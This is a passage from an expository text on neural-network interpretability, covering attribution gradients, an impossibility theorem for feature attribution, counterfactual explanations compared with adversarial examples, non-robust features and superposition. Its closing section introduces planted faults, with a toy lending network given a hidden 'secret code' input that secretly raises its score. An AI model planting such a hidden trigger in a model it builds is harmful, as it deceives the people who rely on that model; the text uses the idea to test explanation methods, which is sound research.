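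We can see this in the lending network by giving it two logits, f for yes and 0 for no. At (0.9, 0.5), f is 1, the probability of yes is 0.73, and the gradient of the yes logit is (0, 4). Adding g = 4x1 − 4x2 to both logits doesn't change any applicant's probability, but the gradient of the yes logit at this point becomes (4, 0), so the map marks income instead of savings.

Gradients of log-probabilities avoid this problem. The log-probability is log p_i = f_i − log Σ_j exp(f_j), and its gradient is

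∇ log p_i = ∇f_i − Σ_j p_j ∇f_j

Adding g to every logit changes the gradient by ∇g − Σ_j p_j ∇g, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. Both versions of the lending network therefore give (0, 1.08). The disadvantage is that this gradient shrinks as the network becomes more certain. With two classes, it equals 1 − p_i times the gradient of the difference between the logits, so at a probability of 99.9 percent it is a thousandth of the gradient of that difference.

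Nobody adds such a function on purpose when training an ordinary classifier, so the derivation doesn't show that existing maps are arbitrary. But it leaves open why logit gradients often resemble the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits implicitly describe how likely different images of each class are, and that ordinary training happens to make this description fairly realistic. When they trained networks to make it more realistic, the gradient maps became more structured. If they are right, the shape of a dog in a map may reflect what photographs of dogs look like more than what the network uses to tell dogs from cats.

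People can also manipulate saliency maps deliberately, as research cited by Poolpol and colleagues has shown.

### An impossibility theorem

Using log-probabilities doesn't remove a more general limit on what users can learn from attributions. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (PNAS, 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues consider someone who wants to infer how a model behaves near a particular input, such as a loan applicant asking whether slightly higher savings would raise their score.

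The theorem has three main assumptions. The first is that the attribution method is complete, in the sense already defined for integrated gradients. The second is that it is linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both assumptions. The third is that the set of possible models includes functions that behave differently near the input but compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this assumption.

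Under these assumptions, no rule for interpreting the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing. In the worst case, a rule's probability of answering yes when the answer is yes and its probability of answering no when the answer is no add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

Two models with one feature show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. One model is f(x) = x. The other, h, rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs increase by 1 between the baseline and the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both models. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises f and lowers h. Someone who sees only the attribution has to treat the two models alike. If they answer "it rises" with probability q, they are right about f with probability q and about h with probability 1 − q, so the two probabilities of being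 right add up to 1. For models with several features, Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to build similar examples from single-feature pieces.

The lending network already contains a mild case of this. With a baseline of (0, 1), integrated gradients gives savings an attribution of −0.57 for the applicant at (0.9, 0.5), even though slightly higher savings would raise the score.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that integrated gradients or SHAP is wrong about any particular trained network, since trained networks may rarely resemble the worst case. Users can also avoid this limit if they know that the model is simple. For a linear model, the sign of a feature's attribution and whether the feature is above or below its baseline value are enough to tell whether increasing it raises the output. The theorem doesn't cover the raw gradient, because the raw gradient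 isn't complete, and it directly measures the effect of very small changes. Complete attributions still correctly divide the difference in output between the input and the baseline among the features, if that is what the user wants to know.

For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the user needs to learn, then running the model on inputs chosen to find that out. Bastani and colleagues did something similar with their pole-balancing controller.

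## Adversarial examples read as counterfactual explanations

An attribution doesn't tell a loan applicant whether higher savings would change the decision. A counterfactual explanation answers that question for one specific change, and anyone can check the answer by running the network on the changed input. The usual aim is to find the input x′ nearest to the original input x that gets a different output:

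minimize d(x, x′) subject to class(x′) ≠ class(x)

Here class(x) is the class the network assigns to x, and d measures distance. Researchers who attack image classifiers solve the same problem to make adversarial examples, so an adversarial example that fools a network might also explain it.

### Searching for the nearest flip

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. Training adjusts a network's weights while the inputs stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input to minimize

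λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output. The first term penalizes outputs far from y′, and the second penalizes moving far from x. They raise λ until the output is close enough to y′. Because the search can stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, they start it from several random inputs and keep the best result.

They tried this on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), entrance exam score and race. For each of five students, they asked what would have to change for the prediction to be 0, the average. One black student had a GPA of 3.3, an exam score of 28.0 and a prediction of −0.77. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black. The table gives the counterfactuals for three measures of distance.

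| Distance | GPA, exam, race (any number) | GPA, exam, race (0 or 1 only) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 |
| Squared changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |

A race value of −0.3 is meaningless, so Wachter and colleagues ran the search separately with race fixed at 0 and at 1, and kept the result nearer to the original input. The GPA of 5.3 is also unrealistic. GPAs vary much less than exam scores, but a two-point change in either counts the same in the unscaled distance.

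They recommend the distance in the last row, which divides the change in each feature k by its median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

The MAD is the median distance from the median. For exam scores of 30, 33, 35, 38 and 60, the median is 35, the distances from it are 5, 2, 0, 3 and 25, and the MAD is 3, so the outlier has little effect. Adding up absolute changes also tends to change few features, which makes the explanation easier to state. The student's explanation becomes "if your exam score were 33.5 and you were white, your predicted grade would be average".

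This is evidence that the prediction depends on race, because an unnecessary change would only have moved the counterfactual further from the original input. The same network made the predictions for the three white students, but their counterfactuals left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues warn that an unchanged feature may still have mattered to the decision.

### How the distance decides the explanation

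A linear score shows the effect of the distance measure most clearly. Suppose the score has weights (3, 4) and a current value of 5, and the output is yes when the score is positive. To flip the output, the changes in the two features must lower the score by 5. Each row of the table gives the smallest change by one measure and the size of that change by all three.

| Measure to minimize | Change | Euclidean length | Total absolute change | Largest single change |
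|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Total absolute change | (0, −1.25) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Largest single change | (−0.71, −0.71) | 1.01 | 1.43 | 0.71 |

All three changes flip the output, but a reader shown the second would learn only about the second feature, and a reader shown the third would think the two features equally important. The explanation also depends on how the features are scaled. If their MADs are 2 and 1, lowering the first feature alone by 1.67 has a scaled distance of 0.83, compared with 1.25 for lowering the second alone. The explanation now includes only the first feature, although the network is the same.

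The Euclidean answer points directly against the gradient, (3, 4). DeepFool, an algorithm for making adversarial examples, uses this fact. It computes the change that would bring the score to zero if the network were linear,

−f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

and repeats the step with the new gradient until the class changes. For the loan applicant at (0.9, 0.5), where f is 1 and the gradient is (0, 4), one step lowers savings by 0.25 and reaches the nearest flip. For the applicant at (0.2, 0.1), the first step raises savings to 0.25. The gradient there is (4, 0), so the second step raises income to 0.25.

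### Whether the two are the same thing

Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they see two differences in practice. Attacks on image classifiers usually make tiny changes to many pixels, whereas a useful explanation changes only a few features. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the set of real images, so they may not show a possible situation. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues do not yet consider counterfactuals reliable explanations for images.

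Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both differences. They cite experiments in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to make a network misclassify an image. That change is as sparse as possible, but it explains nothing. They also point out that adversarial images can still fool a network after being printed and photographed, so they are clearly possible.

Browne and Swift argue that adversarial examples and counterfactuals are formally equivalent but differ in what their features mean to people. A person can reason about income, for example, but not about the redness of one pixel. They suggest that counterfactuals could explain image classifiers by changing meaningful hidden units instead of pixels. An explanation could then say that a picture labelled "building" would have been labelled "car" if a unit that detects hubcaps had been more active. But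 they acknowledge that units with such a clear meaning appear to be the exception. Researchers have found a single unit, for instance, that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

Freiesleben (2020) argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that, by definition, an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. For a classifier that is always right, the picture nearest to a given 3 that it classifies as a 9 is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the picture really is a 9.

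Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be as close to x as possible, whereas an adversarial example only has to lie within some chosen distance of x. An attacker may even prefer a more distant example, since it is more likely to fool other networks too.

Freiesleben argues that a change to a meaningful feature can still be an attack. In his example, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. "Number of pets" is easy to understand, but the change is still a trick. In image recognition, changes that flip the network's output often lead to a wrong label, which he attributes to the huge number of possible images. The nearest image with a different output is likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the network is unreliable on such images.

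Freiesleben's example of a perfect classifier is a convincing reason to keep the definitions separate. But whether a flip is an error depends on the true label, so a search that only runs the network cannot tell which flips are errors. The distinction makes little difference to faithfulness, since the network's response to x′ is the same whether or not it is a mistake. It matters more to the people who use the result, because an engineer may want to find errors, while an applicant needs a change that would make them eligible. Browne and Swift's point about meaning explains why even a true statement about a flip can be useless to both.

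Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the algorithms instead of the concepts. They studied a version of Wachter and colleagues' objective that puts the adjustable weight, here called μ, on the distance. For a linear score with weights w, a target score s and squared Euclidean distance, the best change is

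(s − f(x)) w / (‖w‖² + μ)

With the score from the earlier example and a target of 0, the change is −5 × (3, 4) / (25 + μ). If μ is 5, the change is (−0.5, −0.67), which leaves the score at 0.83 and doesn't flip the output. As μ approaches zero, the change approaches DeepFool's (−0.6, −0.8). Pawelczyk and colleagues state that the two changes coincide at a particular nonzero μ, 1.04 in this example, but under their formula they coincide only when μ is zero.

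They also prove upper bounds on the distance between the results of the two kinds of algorithm. The bounds shrink as the original score approaches the target, but they can be loose. In the example, when μ is 5, the two changes are 0.17 apart and the bound is 4.

Their experiments are better evidence of similarity. They trained networks on census data, to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and on data about criminal defendants. Then they ranked the features by how much each method changed them, and compared the rankings. Between Wachter and colleagues' method and DeepFool, the rank correlation was 0.93 on the census data and 0.97 on the defendant data. It was 0.98 and 1.00 between a counterfactual method and an attack that both searched through a generative model, which produces realistic inputs. But between that counterfactual method and DeepFool, it was only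 0.63 and 0.65. So whether a method was restricted to realistic inputs affected the rankings more than whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

Part of this agreement follows from the set-up. Pawelczyk and colleagues used Euclidean distance throughout and let every feature change, which removes the preference for sparse changes that Wachter and colleagues considered important. They also define an adversarial example only by the change in output, so they don't test Freiesleben's requirement that the example be misclassified.

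### What a verified flip leaves open

The network itself gives x′ a different output, which a single run can confirm. In this respect, a counterfactual is more reliable than a tree, which may disagree with the network on the input being explained. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) note in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that every valid counterfactual therefore has full fidelity, and they argue that fidelity thus doesn't help in choosing among counterfactuals.

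To show this, they trained a network on handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. Wachter and colleagues' method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. The second method, which looks for inputs the network is confident about, returned an image that looked like an adversarial example. The third, REVISE, searches through a generative model, and its image looked much more like a real 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

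A verified flip also doesn't show which rule the network uses. The nearest flip for the loan applicant at (0.9, 0.5) would be the same if the network ignored income and tested only savings. Even with the distance fixed, several flips can be correct answers. An applicant at (0.5, 0.5) would lose the loan if either income or savings fell to 0.25, and both flips are equally near. Freiesleben calls this the Rashomon effect.

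One remedy is to show several counterfactuals, which Wachter and colleagues can find by starting their search from different points. But as Freiesleben points out, someone still has to decide how many to show and which ones. The organization that made the decision may choose those that embarrass it least. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that researchers commonly forbid changes to race, age and gender so that people can act on the result. If a law school did this with the grade-predicting network, its explanations would all be true but would never mention race, even though the predictions would still depend on it.

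Verifying that a flip is the nearest one is also much harder than verifying the flip itself. One run confirms the changed output, but showing that no nearer input flips it requires checking every nearer input. Nearness matters because a larger change can include features that had no effect. Freiesleben describes a loan counterfactual that also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. If gender doesn't affect the model, the changed output is still correct, but the applicant will think gender was a reason for the refusal. An analyst can catch this error by undoing each change in turn and running the model again. If the output stays flipped when gender is set back to female, that change was unnecessary.

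A counterfactual is also not necessarily good advice. Freiesleben notes that someone who needs a higher salary to qualify for a loan may take five years to earn it, and by then the model may reject them because of their age, or the bank may use another model. The counterfactual was still correct about the model at the time.

### Flips that no training data support

A classifier gives every possible input an output, including inputs far from its training data, so it may assign a class to small pockets of inputs with no example of that class nearby. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without leaving the region the classifier assigns to that class. Counterfactuals in isolated pockets are unjustified because they have no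 such path.

They look for such pockets around an input by drawing a ball around it that reaches the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They fill the ball with random points, run the classifier on each one, and link neighbouring points that get the same output. If a group of linked points includes a training example, its points are justified. Otherwise, they widen the search to see whether the group connects to an example farther away.

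On four datasets, between 29 and 81 percent of the test inputs had at least one unjustified point nearby, with the highest figure on data about criminal reoffending. These percentages exaggerate the danger, because a single isolated point is enough for an input to count. On average, 26.6 percent of the candidate counterfactuals around an input were unjustified on the reoffending data, and 0.05 percent on the iris data, a small set of flower measurements.

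Laugel and colleagues then tested three counterfactual methods only on the inputs where more than a quarter of the candidates were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94 to 98 percent of the counterfactuals were still justified. The lowest figure on any dataset was 63 percent. So the methods mostly avoided the pockets, though they had no way to recognize them. The experiments used random forests and a support vector machine (another type of classifier), not neural networks, so they don't show how often networks have this problem.

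An unjustified counterfactual is still faithful to the classifier, because the pocket exists. An engineer would want to know about the pocket, but a doctor might mistake the counterfactual for medical knowledge even though no patient's record supports it. Laugel and colleagues conclude that no existing post-hoc method satisfactorily reflects both the classifier and the data, and they recommend using the training examples where possible.

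### Restricting the search to realistic inputs

Methods such as REVISE are meant to avoid these pockets by allowing only realistic inputs. REVISE first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the input from them. The search changes these numbers instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image the autoencoder can produce. Other methods estimate how common different inputs are and keep the search in regions where inputs are more common.

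Altmeyer and colleagues point out that this has a drawback, because the explanation no longer depends only on the classifier. If a few faint specks can make a network classify a 9 as a 7, an autoencoder that produces only clean digits will never show them. The user sees a convincing 7 and may believe that the network has learned the shape of the digit. The specks might be a fault or a non-robust feature (a pattern that predicts the label but that a tiny change can reverse), but the realistic counterfactual hides them in either case.

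Altmeyer and colleagues' own method, ECCCo, doesn't use a separate generator. It adds two penalties to Wachter and colleagues' objective, one for a low logit for the target class and one for uncertainty about which class is right. They tested it with a measure they call unfaithfulness, which is the average distance from the counterfactual to samples of what the network associates with the target class. They produce these samples by starting from random inputs and repeatedly changing them to raise the target logit, while adding some noise. Implausibility is the average distance from the counterfactual to real examples of the class. Lower values are better for both measures.

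The table gives results for two kinds of network on data about California houses. The second kind also learned to generate realistic inputs during training.

| Method | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Generative networks: unfaithfulness | Generative networks: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
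| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE's counterfactuals looked far more realistic than ECCCo's but were further from what the networks associated with the class. For the generative networks, the two methods scored almost the same on unfaithfulness and similarly on implausibility. This fits Altmeyer and colleagues' view that an explanation should look realistic only if the network has learned what realistic inputs look like.

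ECCCo's advantage for the ordinary networks arises partly because the method and the measure both favour inputs with a high target logit. The measure is also narrower than faithfulness in general. The nearest flip can accurately show what the output depends on near x and still score badly because it lies far from a typical member of the class. And because the samples depend on a logit, two networks with identical probabilities could get different unfaithfulness scores for the same counterfactual, the same weakness that Srinivas and Fleuret found in logit gradients.

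## What adversarial examples reveal about the features a network uses

If a few faint specks make a network classify a handwritten 9 as a 7, the cause may be an accident of training, or the specks may contain a non-robust feature that does help to tell 7s from 9s. In the second case, the network may also depend on that feature to classify ordinary images, and a faithful explanation would have to include it.

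### From one image to many networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched, much as counterfactual methods do, for the smallest change to an image that made the network output a chosen wrong class. For every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see.

The size of an adversarial change doesn't explain its effect. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51 percent of them correctly. Adversarial changes about 6 percent as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

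The changes also partly carried over to other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training digits into two halves, made adversarial examples for a network trained on the first half, and enlarged the changes somewhat. A network of a different size, trained on the same half, got 98 percent of these examples wrong. A network trained on the other half got 43 percent wrong, while random noise of the same strength caused errors on less than 3 percent. Without the enlargement, these two networks got only 26.2 and 5.9 percent wrong. The original changes were therefore mostly specific to one network, but part of their effect carried over even to a network trained on different digits.

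Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in pockets of very low probability, scattered so densely that there is one near almost every image. They could not explain why the same examples fool different networks. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) made the guess less satisfying by showing that a single faint pattern, added to almost any photograph, usually changes a network's output and also works on other networks.

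### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial changes alter patterns that networks use because they predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. If the label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when it tends to agree with the label:

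E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robust if it remains useful after the worst small change δ that an attacker could make:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small change to the input can make it misleading. Suppose a faint texture makes every pixel 0.01 brighter than average in pictures of cats and 0.01 darker in pictures of dogs, while the animal's shape makes one region 0.5 brighter or darker. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.02 can turn the cat's texture into the dog's, but can only weaken the shape from 0.5 to 0.48. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour the shape over the texture.

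### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that appear to have the wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and change the image slightly so that the network assigns it to that class.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
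4. Train a new network on the relabelled images only.
5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

They chose the target classes in two ways. In the random version, a picture of a dog could get any label. In the fixed version, the original class determined the new one, so every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "bird". The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and from a restricted version of ImageNet.

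| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who studied the fixed version would learn to call dog-shaped things "cats", and a network that learned the same rule would get nearly every ordinary test image wrong. In the random version, visible shapes are almost unrelated to the labels, so a network that relied on them would get about 10 percent of CIFAR-10 test images right, the same as guessing.

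The useful information must therefore come from the perturbations. But the test images are unperturbed, so a pattern that only exploited a flaw in the first network would not help classify them. The new network can succeed only if the perturbations resemble something that occurs in ordinary images of the target class.

Another possible explanation for the results is that the perturbations add a faint trace of the target's visible shape. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that such traces could account for a small amount of accuracy in the random version. They are a less likely explanation in the fixed version, because there the much stronger visible shapes point to the wrong answer. The fixed version also shows that a network can learn the faint patterns even when visible shapes predict the training labels, but not how much an ordinary network relies on those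 patterns when they agree with the shapes.

This account also explains why adversarial examples carry over between networks, since networks trained on similar data will probably learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed version, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from this version were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

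### Adversarial bugs

Some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. In a 2019 reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran made examples that fooled one network but not others. A new network trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call such examples adversarial bugs and repeated both the Ilyas and Nakkiran experiments on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples reached test accuracies of 62.0 percent with random targets and 33.4 percent with fixed ones. When the perturbations were chosen not to affect other networks, accuracy fell to 11.3 and 7.8 percent, about what guessing would achieve.

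To find out how common the bugs are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They measured how far the perturbation moved the four networks' average output for each image, using a distance between probability distributions, and divided the result by the typical distance between the outputs for ordinary images of the two classes. A value of 1 means the perturbation shifts the other networks' output as much as a real change of class typically would, while a value near 0 means it has little effect on networks other than the one under attack.

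The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples with a value below 0.10. It includes a network trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favours weights that keep errors low even when they change slightly.

| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

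SAM made bugs rarer but didn't make the useful patterns harder to alter. Altering them took an average change of 0.013 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) with either method, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed inputs. This is good evidence that bugs and non-robust features are separate weaknesses, although Crawford and colleagues expect many examples to involve both. Their measure may also count some bugs as features, because all five networks share a design and could share its flaws.

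Bugs are most common among the smallest changes, which is a concern for reading adversarial examples as explanations because counterfactual methods look for the smallest change that flips the label. Crawford and colleagues did not search for that change, but their results suggest that it will often be a bug. Such a counterfactual is faithful to the network at that exact input but reveals very little about how it classifies anything else. A simple way to check for a bug is to shift, rotate or recolour the changed image slightly. Ordinary adversarial examples, made with changes of up to 16 out of 255, kept their wrong label 95.1 percent of the time after such alterations, while examples designed to be bugs kept it 3.9 percent of the time and usually returned to the correct class.

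### Whether the patterns matter outside supervised training

Ilyas and colleagues used only supervised training, in which networks learn from images with class labels. The patterns might be shortcuts that are useful only for predicting those labels, rather than a general property of images. A network trained in some other way might then not use them.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) provide only indirect evidence against this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, which offers a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90 percent confident of a particular class, then repeated this many times to see how much the resulting images varied. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that the network confidently assigned to one class varied in about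 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of the class varied in about 10. If each class takes up so much of the space of possible images, every photograph lies close to all the other classes.

They found the same mismatch in CLIP, which learns to match images with captions instead of fixed labels. Fort had already shown that CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial examples, so the weakness is not limited to networks trained on class labels. The images that CLIP matched to a string of random letters varied in as many directions as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom", which suggests that much of this variation has nothing to do with useful patterns. But Salvatore and colleagues did not test whether the faint patterns help CLIP recognize ordinary images, so the objection remains open.

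### Superposition

A network can also be vulnerable because of the way it stores features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions (numbers available to store them in), so the features have to share. Suppose a network has to store the evidence for four classes in just two numbers:

h = (cat − frog, dog − ship)

The network uses the first number as the score for "cat" and its negative as the score for "frog", and does the same with the second number for "dog" and "ship". This works well as long as few images contain evidence for several classes at once. If an image has 0.6 units of cat evidence and 0.5 of dog evidence, the network gives "cat" a score of 0.6 and "dog" a score of 0.5, and outputs "cat".

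Adding 0.2 units of frog evidence lowers the cat score to 0.4, so the output becomes "dog", although the image still contains more evidence for a cat than for anything else. This side effect of one feature on another is called interference. An attacker can cause the same error with smaller changes by spreading them across all three features. If the cat evidence falls by 0.04 and the dog and frog evidence each rise by 0.04, the scores are 0.52 for "cat" and 0.54 for "dog", even though the cat evidence, at 0.56, is still greater than the dog evidence, at 0.54.

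In general, each feature i has a direction v_i in the space of stored numbers and a strength a_i. The network's reading of feature j is

a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i)

The second term is the interference. It disappears if all the directions are at right angles to each other, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this account on small networks with a task like the one above. The correct class is always the one with the most evidence, so they could recalculate the correct answer after every attack and confirm that a changed prediction was an error. They used the networks' weights to predict the most efficient attack, and a standard attack algorithm found almost the same one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same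 direction). When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

They also varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. With uncorrelated inputs, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5 percent of attacks on one network worked on another. Strong correlations made the networks arrange their features in nearly the same way, and 98 percent of attacks carried over. This gives a second explanation for the shared adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues found.

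The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would change the scores of the classes it wasn't aimed at. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but 0.16 when it had ten. The high correlation follows partly, and almost automatically, from the layer's size, since ten scores calculated from two numbers cannot vary independently. The two-dimensional network was also only 58.7 percent accurate, compared with 89.3 percent for the ten-dimensional one. Without a narrow layer, they obtained correlations of up to 0.79 by penalizing large weights, which made the network use fewer dimensions.

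Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but they don't claim that it is necessary, and they present their account as an addition to that of Ilyas and colleagues. Both accounts seem to be needed. Interference explains how adding evidence for frogs to an image of a cat can make a network classify it as a dog. But a network trained on many such examples would learn to associate evidence for frogs with the label "dog", which would not help it classify ordinary images. So interference alone probably doesn't explain the 43.7 percent accuracy in the relabelling experiment.

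Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the two accounts. He trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and reproduce them. He made 30 features strong, to represent robust ones, and 70 weak, to represent non-robust ones. Networks given adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features in all four settings, while those given ordinary training kept all 100 in two of them. Dropping features leaves fewer to pack into the same space, which would explain an earlier finding that adversarial training reduces superposition.

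But the strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones, and the size of the attack depended on the whole input. By a rough calculation, the attack's size was about 1, while no weak feature was larger than 0.2. The networks may have dropped the weak features simply because the attack was large enough to hide them. Elimadi acknowledges that strength is only an approximation of robustness and that the result still has to be tested on real networks.

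### Medical images and ordinary photographs

Medical images contain useful non-robust features too. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets on five medical tasks. The new networks did better than chance on all five, reaching 59.24 percent on tissue samples (chance is 11 percent) and 81.62 percent on chest X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50 percent). The paper did not test fixed targets, so faint traces of visible shapes may have contributed to these results.

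Mouton and colleagues also trained networks adversarially to make them rely mainly on robust features. This lowered accuracy on the tissue samples from 88.55 to 76.08 percent. But when they altered the test images, for example by blurring them or changing the contrast, the adversarially trained network was 45.78 percent accurate, compared with 24.89 percent for the ordinary one. The same happened on three of the other four tasks, but not on pneumonia. Adversarial training would therefore lower accuracy at a hospital whose images closely resemble the training data, but might raise it at one with different scanners. They tested only artificial alterations of small images, so they don't know whether the benefit extends to real differences between hospitals.

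The patterns can also cause mistakes on images that nobody has altered. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 10 percent of the photographs, and only the adversarially trained one was right on another 4.3 percent. When Zhang and colleagues removed fine detail from the photographs in this second group, the ordinary network classified up to 31.8 percent of the group correctly.

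That recovery is less striking than it sounds, because the images were selected for being ones the ordinary network got wrong, so any alteration could only improve its score. Cropping 2 percent from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, but almost as many others joined it. A more informative test transferred the fine detail from these images to photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network then repeated the original mistake in only 0.17 percent of cases. The fine detail caused the mistake only in combination with the rest of its own image, so an explanation that showed it alone would be misleading.

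### Plausible explanations that leave the patterns out

The relabelling experiment shows how a viewer could misinterpret a saliency map. Suppose that the network trained with fixed targets correctly classifies an ordinary photograph of a dog, and a saliency map highlights the dog's head. Most people would conclude that the network recognized the head by its shape. But its training images paired that shape with the label of another class, so it must have given the right answer despite the shape. The map may still be right about the location, if the faint pattern lies on the head, but the viewer would be wrong about what the network detected there.

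With an ordinary network, shape and pattern usually support the same answer, and the map would not show which mattered more. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, nobody can expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". They argue that methods that make explanations look cleaner, including SmoothGrad, hide features the network uses. Realistic counterfactuals like those from REVISE can also hide these features.

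This conclusion is a little too strong, because some of the patterns become visible with the right processing. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that many networks produced for the same image. This largely cancelled the noise specific to each network and revealed recognizable shapes, such as the outline of a frog. But the average shows what the networks have in common, and a user usually wants to know about one of them. An explanation can also be useful without containing a recognizable shape. It could show, for example, that removing fine detail that a radiologist would ignore changes a diagnosis. A doctor could act on that warning without knowing what the detail represents.

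The other way to resolve the conflict is to change the network. Adversarial training makes it rely less on faint patterns, and its gradient maps often become clearer. In an example from Mouton et al., the map for an adversarially trained network concentrated on the area around the kidney in a CT scan, while the map for an ordinary network looked like noise. If the ordinary network relied on patterns that look like noise, its map may have been what one would expect, and smoothing it to resemble the other would have hidden the difference between the two networks.

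## Planted faults and user studies

Nobody has a complete list of the non-robust features that an ordinary network uses, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation has left one out. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault. They alter the training data so that the network learns a rule of their choosing, confirm that it follows the rule, and count how often an explanation fails to lead people to it.

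The lending network shows why such a fault can be hard to find. Suppose someone adds a third input, x3, which is 1 if the application form contains a secret code and 0 otherwise:

f = 4 min(x1, x2) − 1 + 8 ReLU(x3 − 0.5)

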